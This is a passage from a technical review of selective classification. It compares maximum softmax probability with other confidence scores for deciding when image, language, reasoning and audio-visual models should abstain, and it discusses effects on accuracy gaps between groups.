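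SIRC, their own method, keeps MSP in charge unless a second score gives strong evidence that the input is unfamiliar. One choice for the second score is the residual, the part of the network's feature vector that lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary. A large residual suggests an unfamiliar input. Let $m$ be the number of standard deviations by which an input's familiarity falls below the training average. With their default settings,

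$$\text{SIRC} = -(1-\text{MSP})\,(1+e^{\,m-3})$$

The second factor is 1.05 for an input of average familiarity and never falls below 1, so inputs of average or higher familiarity keep almost the same order as under MSP. The factor rises to 2 at three standard deviations below average familiarity and to 8.4 at five. An input with an MSP of 0.95 that is five standard deviations below average (score −0.42) therefore ranks below an input of average familiarity with an MSP of 0.70 (score −0.31).

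SIRC's design also limits the damage when the second score is useless. On colonoscopy images, the residual alone had an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than random, but SIRC scored 0.955, compared with 0.958 for MSP.

SIRC has done less well on covariate shift, which it wasn't designed for. Heng and Soh found that it ranked predictions worse than MSP did for both of their main image classifiers. Shin and Kim found that the version of SIRC that uses the residual matched or beat MSP in 289 of 385 tests, but in the worst case its AUROC was 0.039 lower than MSP's.

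### Distances to right and wrong training examples

Many detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Heng and Soh adapted this to detect errors by measuring two distances, one to training examples the classifier got right and one to those it got wrong.

Their nearest-neighbour version, Δ-KNN, follows from a standard way of estimating density. Let $u$ be the distance from the input to the $k$-th nearest right example and $v$ the distance to the $k$-th nearest wrong one. If $N_c$ examples are right and the features have $d$ dimensions, the density of right examples near the input is proportional to $k/(N_c u^d)$. The same formula with $N_w$ and $v$ gives the density of wrong ones. The ratio of the two is

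$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \approx \frac{N_w}{N_c}\left(\frac{v}{u}\right)^d$$

which increases with $\ln v-\ln u$, the Δ-KNN score. By the likelihood-ratio argument, ranking by this score is optimal with unlimited data. In practice Heng and Soh average the log-distances to the nearest 25 to 50 examples. A second version, Δ-MDS, describes the right and wrong examples by bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and compares the distances to their centres.

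The scores were tested on CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, and on EVA, which was trained on ImageNet labels. The table gives the average NAURC over four test sets: ordinary ImageNet images alone, and three mixtures of those images with shifted ones (newly collected photographs, sketches or corrupted images).

| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.479 | 0.264 |
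| Plain nearest-neighbour distance | 0.567 | 0.282 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.235 | 0.188 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.263 | 0.180 |
| Logit margin | 0.239 | 0.172 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 0.187 | 0.166 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 0.193 | 0.157 |

Distances work much better when they account for the classifier's errors. But the logit margin, which needs no training examples, achieves 82% of the best improvement over MSP for CLIP and 86% for EVA. Heng and Soh also left MSP's temperature at 1. Lowering it moves the ranking towards that of the margin, so a tuned MSP might have closed much of the gap.

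Shift also doesn't explain why MSP did so badly with CLIP, because its NAURC was worse on ordinary ImageNet images (0.542) than on the mixture with corrupted ones (0.328). The new scores corrected a ranking that was already poor before any shift. On Amazon product reviews, where the margin did slightly worse than MSP, adding Δ-MDS to MSP lowered NAURC on shifted reviews only from 0.401 to 0.387.

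The distances also require labelled examples, though not the whole training set. On ordinary ImageNet images with CLIP, Δ-KNN plus the margin scored 0.187 with all the labelled images and 0.200 with a tenth of them. With a thousandth, it scored 0.245, about the same as the margin alone (0.246).

### CANARY: adding the feature residual to MSP

The most careful attempt to improve on MSP under shift starts from what MSP leaves out. ViT-B/16 describes each image by 768 features and computes the logits from them. For a small change $\delta$ in the features $\phi$,

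$$\text{MSP}(\phi+\delta)\approx \text{MSP}(\phi)+g\cdot\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the MSP. Only movement along $g$ changes the MSP to first order. At any given image, MSP is therefore locally blind to the other 767 of the 768 directions. The blind directions differ from image to image, because $g$ does.

This doesn't by itself show that MSP has a defect. Any smooth score has a single gradient at each point, so even a perfect estimate of the correctness probability would be just as insensitive to small changes perpendicular to its gradient. MSP's ranking suffers only if the probability of being correct changes in a direction where MSP doesn't. Shin and Kim accept that the argument shows only where an additional signal could lie, and they ran experiments to find which signals help.

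Those experiments showed that a score can be good on its own and still add little to MSP. Comparing an image with examples of its predicted class, instead of with the whole training set, raised the AUROC of a distance score by 5.6 percentage points. Combining the score with MSP shrank this advantage to about 0.2 points, presumably because MSP already reflects how well the image fits its class. Comparing by class was still useful on ImageNet-A, where comparing with the whole training set made ViT-B/16's ranking worse than with MSP alone.

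Their method, CANARY, needs no further training of the network and has four steps:

1. Take the features of the training images that the network classifies correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most. Remove those directions from the features of any new image. What is left is the residual, which has 256 dimensions for ViT-B/16.
2. Measure the distance from the new image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
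3. Turn both the distance and the MSP into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, so that a high percentile means a typical, trustworthy prediction. Call them $s_r$ for the residual and $s_m$ for MSP.
4. Combine them as

$$S = w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

Shin and Kim use ordinary validation images to choose the weight $w$, so CANARY needs no shifted data. Suppose one prediction has an MSP percentile of 0.60 and a residual percentile of 0.02, and another has percentiles of 0.40 and 0.50. With $w=0.8$ they score −1.19 and −0.87, so the second ranks higher despite its lower MSP. With $w=0.95$ they score −0.68 and −0.91, so the first ranks higher, as it would by MSP alone.

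The main test evaluated each of five networks on 77 shifted test sets: 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. CANARY matched or improved on MSP's E-AURC in 382 of the 385 cases and on its AUROC in 379. Its largest drop in AUROC was 0.0002, within the variation between random seeds. The last two columns of the table below give AUROC averaged over the shifted sets.

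| Network | MSP on ordinary images | Weight on MSP | MSP under shift | CANARY under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

The better MSP ranks ordinary images, the less CANARY adds. The gain falls from 0.0088 for EfficientNet-B4 to 0.0008 for ViT-B/16. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law, but they observed it only in the networks they tested and have no derivation for it. An engineer can still measure MSP's AUROC on ordinary validation images to estimate whether CANARY is worth the extra work.

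The figure of 382 out of 385 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all but ten of the cases are corrupted copies of the same validation images and so are far from independent. A weight of 0.95 also keeps the score close to MSP, so large losses and large gains are both unlikely. On ImageNet-A, where the ranking was worst, CANARY raised ResNet-50's AUROC only from 0.554 to 0.556. The biggest improvement was on ImageNet-R with EfficientNet-B4, from 0.813 to 0.841.

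CANARY's advantage is its consistency. On ImageNet-R another score, fDBD, beat it on all five networks, but fDBD matched MSP in only 53 of the 385 cases overall. FD-Shifts similarly found that methods that won on one dataset lost on another. On ViT-L/16, whose MSP already ranks very well, CANARY fell slightly behind MSP on 11 of the 77 sets. CANARY also can't detect an error when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class, because such an image has an ordinary residual.

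The comparison's 19 baselines include neither normalised logits nor a temperature tuned for ranking, the two repairs that worked for many of Cattelan and Silva's classifiers. Better use of the logits may therefore remove some of the same error that CANARY removes. Combining the residual with a repaired logit score would show how much the residual adds.

### Accuracy gaps between groups

A selector can lower the average error rate while making the classifier less accurate for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this on five datasets in which a label usually occurs with an irrelevant feature (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020). In chest X-rays, for instance, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube to treat it. A network can learn to rely on the tube and then miss the fluid in patients without one, who may still be undiagnosed.

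Abstaining by MSP improved average accuracy on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, going from full to half coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, where the network predicts hair colour from photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell as the network abstained more. On the other three datasets, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

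Jones and colleagues explain this through the distribution of a signed confidence, which they call the margin (a different quantity from the logit margin). It equals the confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. With two classes, they measure confidence as half the log-odds of the MSP, so an MSP of 0.5 gives zero and an MSP of 0.88 gives 1. A selector with threshold $\tau$ discards every margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the margins, the accuracy of the remaining answers is

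$$A(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}$$

For symmetric margin distributions that satisfy a mild condition on their shape, including the normal distribution, the effect of raising the threshold provably depends on the accuracy before any abstention. Raising it never lowers accuracy if that initial accuracy is at least 50%, and never improves accuracy otherwise. Three groups with normally distributed margins and a standard deviation of 1 illustrate both cases.

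| Average margin in the group | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at $\tau=1$ | Share of the group answered at $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, most of the mass lies on the wrong side of zero, so abstaining on examples near zero leaves mainly confident errors. CelebA fits this pattern because accuracy in its worst group was below 50% before any abstention.

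Even when every group gains, the worst group tends to gain less than its share. Jones and colleagues compared MSP with a hypothetical selector that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them over the groups at random. MSP did substantially worse than this selector on the worst group. They also proved a condition that MSP must meet to do at least as well as the selector on that group at every threshold. If the worst group has a 35% error rate and the rest have 5%, the density of predictions at zero confidence must be at least seven times as high in the worst group as in the rest. In their simulations with normal distributions, groups rarely met the condition.

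Even an exact MSP can widen the gaps between groups that Jones and colleagues define by the true label as well as the irrelevant feature, such as blond men, so wider gaps don't always mean the ranking is at fault. Suppose the true probability of "blond" is 0.1 on 80% of the photographs and 0.6 on the rest. A classifier with exact probabilities answers "not blond" with a confidence of 0.9 on the first set and "blond" with a confidence of 0.6 on the second, and is right about 60% of the blond people. A threshold of 0.75 raises overall accuracy from 84% to 90%, but the classifier is then wrong about every blond person it still classifies. The ranking is optimal for the average error rate, and no recalibration could help that group.

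If the photograph determines the label, however, a correct ranking places right answers ahead of wrong ones in every group, so abstaining cannot lower any group's accuracy. The fall in accuracy on CelebA is therefore evidence of a ranking error only to the extent that the photographs leave little doubt about hair colour.

Because the gaps at full coverage cause much of the problem, Jones and colleagues tried to close them before abstaining. They used group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The worst group's margins then became much more like those of the other groups, and abstaining raised the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets. The accuracy rose about as fast as it would with the imaginary selector, apart from small gaps on the X-rays and on a set of bird photographs. Group DRO requires a group label for every training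 example, which developers often don't have.

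## Tests on language and multimodal models

### From listed answers to free text

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. At each step it computes a logit for every token and applies a softmax. MSP works almost unchanged when the model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter. We can apply the softmax to only the logits for A to D and use the largest probability as the confidence.

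A softmax over the whole vocabulary can rank questions differently from one over the answer letters alone, because some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't answers. Suppose the model gives A 0.60 on one question, the other letters 0.10 in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.30. On another question, it gives A 0.70 and the other letters 0.30 in total. The second question ranks higher over the whole vocabulary (0.70 against 0.60), but the first ranks higher over the letters alone (0.86 against 0.70). Leaving out the other tokens makes sense if the model just tends to begin with "The answer is", but it may discard useful information if the model puts little probability on the letters because no option fits.

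Free text has no fixed list of classes, so a model can split its probability among several phrasings of the same answer. Suppose it gives "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" a probability of 0.30 each, and wrong answers a total of 0.10. Paris then has a probability of 0.90, but the most likely string scores only 0.30. A question on which the model splits its probability evenly between two cities, with one phrasing for each, would score 0.50 and rank as more confident.

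Length also distorts the score. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which removes the penalty for length but can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a model assigns 0.50 to a crucial name and 1 to each of the other 99 tokens, the geometric mean is 0.993.

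Even the total probability of all phrasings of an answer is only the probability that the model gives that answer, not that the answer is right. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it with high probability. A low probability is also ambiguous, because the question may have several correct answers or no good one, as Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) point out in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*.

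### Early results with BERT

Before chat models, researchers mostly tested selection on BERT, a small language model fine-tuned for one task at a time. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT to answer questions by marking a span of text in a passage, so the classes were the possible spans. They trained it on the SQuAD dataset and tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and a second dataset with different questions or passages. They averaged the results over 20 such set-ups.

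With MSP and an error limit of 20%, the model could answer 48.2% of the questions, while an oracle could answer 74.9%. MSP worked well within SQuAD, but the model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions relative to the familiar ones.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a small model to predict whether BERT's answer was right, using the lengths of the passage and the answer and the five largest softmax outputs. Coverage rose to 53.7% with this predictor trained on SQuAD alone, and to 56.1% when half of its training examples came from a third dataset. Monte Carlo dropout, averaged over 30 passes, reached 57.5% without extra labels. The answers were the same under every score, so the gains came entirely from ranking.

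Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, found much smaller gains over MSP on 17 datasets, and no method beat it both consistently and by a large margin. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, Monte Carlo dropout lowered AURC by an average of only 0.28 percentage points when the inputs resembled the training data. Gains were negligible on unfamiliar data, and most alternatives did worse than MSP on inputs designed to mislead the model.

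This may be because Varshney and colleagues evaluated each unfamiliar dataset separately, so their tests did not require MSP to rank familiar questions against unfamiliar ones, the task it failed at in Kamath and colleagues' study.

Predicting correctness did help on one dataset of sentence pairs from dialogues. The classifier was right 94% of the time when it predicted that one sentence followed from the other, 91% when it predicted a contradiction, and 76% when it predicted neither. A predictor that is given the classifier's chosen label can use these differences, much as separate thresholds for each class would.

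Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, compared Monte Carlo dropout with MSP by fine-tuning BERT ten times on each of six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They estimate that dropout beats MSP in 62% to 85% of trials on a measure of ranking that equals AUROC apart from ties. They calculated that interval as if all 60 trials were independent, but each task supplied ten of them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

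The answers came from an ordinary pass through the network, and dropout was used only to score them. The comparison therefore tests only how well the scores rank the answers, unlike the ensemble comparisons on CIFAR-100. But a count of wins doesn't show how large they were, so frequent wins are consistent with the small gains that Varshney and colleagues found.

### Chat models on multiple-choice questions

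Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. They told each model to reply with a letter and recorded the letter's probability in the softmax over the whole vocabulary. The table shows results for seven of the models, averaged over the five datasets and two wordings of the instructions.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of MSP |
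|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Most of the 14 models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Accuracy correlated much more strongly with AUROC, at 0.83. Plaut and colleagues expect ranking, but not calibration, to keep improving as models become more capable.

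Some of that correlation comes from models barely better than guessing. A model that guesses on every question has about the same chance of being right each time, so no score can rank its answers well. Among the stronger models, accuracy predicts AUROC less reliably. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, but their AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.76. In Galil and colleagues' survey of image classifiers, accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated.

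Plaut and colleagues were puzzled that the average AUROC on WinoGrande was only 0.579, although the average accuracy of 59.3% was similar to that on other datasets. Guessing may also explain this result, because WinoGrande questions have two options and 59.3% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUROC of 0.777 on WinoGrande.

To test abstention, Plaut and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus two for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, a calibrated model should then answer whenever its confidence exceeds two thirds. Because these models were overconfident, the researchers instead used 20 labelled questions to choose each model's threshold. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 60.0 to 65.2.

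Rabanser and Papernot tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, using the MSP of the first answer token. They conclude that the larger model comes closer to the oracle because its E-AURC is lower. NAURC, calculated here from the accuracy and E-AURC, leads to a different conclusion.

| Model and test | Accuracy | E-AURC | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
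| 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The larger model makes fewer errors, but its ranking is no closer to perfect. Two models are too few to overturn the trend across Plaut and colleagues' 14 models, but this result is another reason not to assume that ranking improves with accuracy.

On the quarter of MMLU questions that Rabanser and Papernot classed as noisiest, the smaller model's E-AURC was 0.316, against 0.018 on the easiest quarter. The higher figure implies a NAURC of at least 0.86, which is close to that of a random ranking. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this to noisy labels, but they sorted the questions by agreement between people and language models, so the noisiest quarter may also contain questions that are simply hard for models. Temperature scaling lowered the smaller model's ECE without reducing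 E-AURC, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both.

### Calibration and ranking after post-training

Developers make a chat model by taking a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and post-training it to follow instructions and give better answers. Plaut and colleagues contrast their results with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which found that one series of base models was well calibrated. The only fine-tuned model in that study was quite miscalibrated, which suggests that post-training caused the miscalibration.

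That change would have harmed the ranking only if post-training raised confidence unevenly, for example more on some topics than on others.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's uncertainty information without erasing it. Their AUROC results show that the better chat models retain useful information. The results don't show how much was lost, because Kadavath and colleagues measured the calibration of the base models' MSP but not its ranking. Measuring both ECE and AUROC on the same model before and after post-training would separate distortion from loss.

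### Reasoning models and agreement between answers

A reasoning model writes out a trace of intermediate steps $r$ before its final answer $a$. The natural counterpart of MSP is the total probability of the answer over all the traces the model might write for question $x$:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

The softmax at the answer token gives only the probability of the answer given the one reasoning trace the model wrote. Suppose the model's reasoning leads to 12 in 60% of attempts and to 14 in the rest, and the model then copies the result with near certainty. The answer token's probability is close to 1 in both cases, although the total probabilities of the two answers are 0.60 and 0.40.

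Repeated sampling can estimate an answer's total probability. The user generates one answer, then generates more and counts how many match the first. If the model picks a letter without reasoning, this only gives a noisy estimate of the letter's softmax probability. If the model reasons first, the count reflects variation between reasoning traces, which the answer token's probability in a single trace does not.

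*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested this on nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, using questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset.

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean over the whole response | 0.655 | 0.197 |
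| Geometric mean over the answer tokens | 0.622 | 0.296 |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.635 | 0.268 |
| Whole-response mean, recalibrated | 0.647 | 0.069 |
| Learned agreement score | 0.708 | 0.084 |
| Same kind of predictor, trained on correctness labels | 0.732 | 0.051 |
| Agreement with 100 further samples | 0.836 | 0.090 |

Recalibration removed about two thirds of the calibration error but left the ranking slightly worse, probably because isotonic regression creates ties. Recalibration can therefore easily correct the bad scale of these post-trained models' token probabilities, but not their weak ranking.

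Agreement with 100 samples ranked answers far better, but it requires about a hundred times as much computation. Zollo and colleagues' cheaper method learns to predict agreement in advance:

1. For each training question, generate an answer and one or more further answers, and record whether each one matches the first. No one has to know the correct answer.
2. Train a logistic regression to predict these matches from the model's internal state at the end of the first answer. A single match is only a 0 or a 1, but its average is the true agreement rate, so the noise cancels out over many questions.
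3. Recalibrate the predictions by isotonic regression on separate questions, again using matches.

The finished system generates only one answer per question. The version in the table used five answers per training question and improved AUROC by less than a third as much as full sampling did. Using correctness labels raised AUROC only to 0.732, so the main limitation is probably the limited information in a single response.

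Agreement can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. But it needs only the text of the answers, so it also works when a provider withholds token probabilities. The learned score can also work without token probabilities. When Zollo and colleagues replaced the model's internal state with a second model's representation of the question and answer, AUROC was almost the same, at 0.705.

OpenAI's interface gave Plaut and colleagues probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo but no logits, so they couldn't use the largest logit as a score. A user with the probability of every answer option could still apply temperature scaling or normalise the centred logits, because the log probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant shared by all classes.

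*Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation* (Zakrzewski, Shpir and colleagues, 2026) tests a classifier that finds an object in a scanned room from a description such as "the chair by the window". It compares the final network's MSP to that network's agreement with nine copies saved earlier in training. MSP had the higher AUROC when the room held several objects of the right kind (0.747 against 0.709), but agreement did better when there was only one (0.868 against 0.843).

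All ten copies agreed on 18.4% of the harder descriptions, and 35.3% of those answers were wrong. Of the same number of answers chosen by MSP, 29.4% were wrong. Copies from one training run probably share many mistakes, and counting votes discards each copy's confidence. Rabanser's proposal to use saved copies as a low-compute ensemble may therefore work better with their softmax outputs than with votes alone.

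In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let a model abstain before it finishes reasoning. A small network reads the model's internal state after each token and estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. Generation stops when this estimate falls below the value of abstaining, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. This is Chow's rule applied at every token, except that the model may abandon a line of reasoning that would later have recovered. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 was right 43% of the time without abstention. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 91% of the rest right, compared with 75% for the best alternative tested.

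### Audio-visual questions and two correction heads

In audio-visual question answering, a system answers questions about a video with sound, such as how many instruments are playing. The systems that Tran and colleagues studied choose from a fixed list of answers, so MSP applies directly. The most accurate one, QA-TIGER, correctly answers over 77% of the questions in MUSIC-AVQA, a dataset of musical performances. But if MSP decides when to abstain and at most 1% of the answers given may be wrong, QA-TIGER can answer only 14.3% of the questions, compared with 78.1% for an oracle.

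Tran and colleagues keep MSP and add two small networks, or heads. Both read the logits and the features in which QA-TIGER combines the video, sound and question. The residual risk head makes its own estimate $b(x)$ of the probability that the answer is right. The confidence gating head sets a weight $\alpha(x)$ between 0 and 1, which determines how far to trust MSP on that input:

$$s(x)=\alpha(x)\,\text{MSP}(x)+(1-\alpha(x))\,b(x)$$

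Suppose one answer has an MSP of 0.95, but the first head estimates 0.30 and the second gives the MSP a weight of 0.4. Its score is 0.56. Another answer has an MSP of 0.80, an estimate of 0.85 and a weight of 0.7, so it scores 0.815 and ranks higher despite its lower MSP.

The heads are trained together on validation questions, each labeled by whether QA-TIGER answered it correctly. If MSP is higher than the other estimate and the answer is wrong, training lowers the weight on MSP. QA-TIGER stays frozen, so its answers don't change and any gain comes from ranking them better. The table gives QA-TIGER's coverage on three datasets. MUSIC-AVQA-R has separate tests for common and rare questions, and MUSIC-AVQA v2.0 has a balanced and a biased test set.

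| Test set | 1% errors, MSP | 1% errors, with heads | 5% errors, MSP | 5% errors, with heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIC-AVQA | 14.3% | 17.2% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| MUSIC-AVQA-R, common | 6.0% | 6.1% | 18.6% | 20.6% |
| MUSIC-AVQA-R, rare | 0.2% | 6.5% | 13.5% | 14.6% |
| Version 2.0, balanced | 2.4% | 10.6% | 35.0% | 39.8% |
| Version 2.0, biased | 1.5% | 8.9% | 35.1% | 40.9% |

The gains are largest at strict error limits. On MUSIC-AVQA with 20% errors allowed, coverage rose only from 91.8% to 92.0%. Over the whole curve, AURC fell from 0.0867 to 0.0841, or from about 0.29 to 0.28 in NAURC.

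Coverage at 1% errors can change a lot when a single confident error moves in the ranking. In a test of 1,000 questions, 14.3% coverage means 143 answers with at most one mistake. Monte Carlo dropout reached 16.8% coverage at 1% errors on MUSIC-AVQA, close to the heads' 17.2%, but did slightly worse than plain MSP at 5% errors.

Tran and colleagues also compared ten combinations of inputs for the heads on the MUSIC-AVQA test set and adopted the best. Only that combination beat MSP at a 1% error rate, so the improvement from 14.3% to 17.2% is probably overstated. The results on the other two datasets are better evidence because they weren't used to choose the combination. A temperature tuned for selection might achieve part of the same gain, but Tran and colleagues left temperature scaling out of the comparison because they mistakenly believed that it can't change the ranking.
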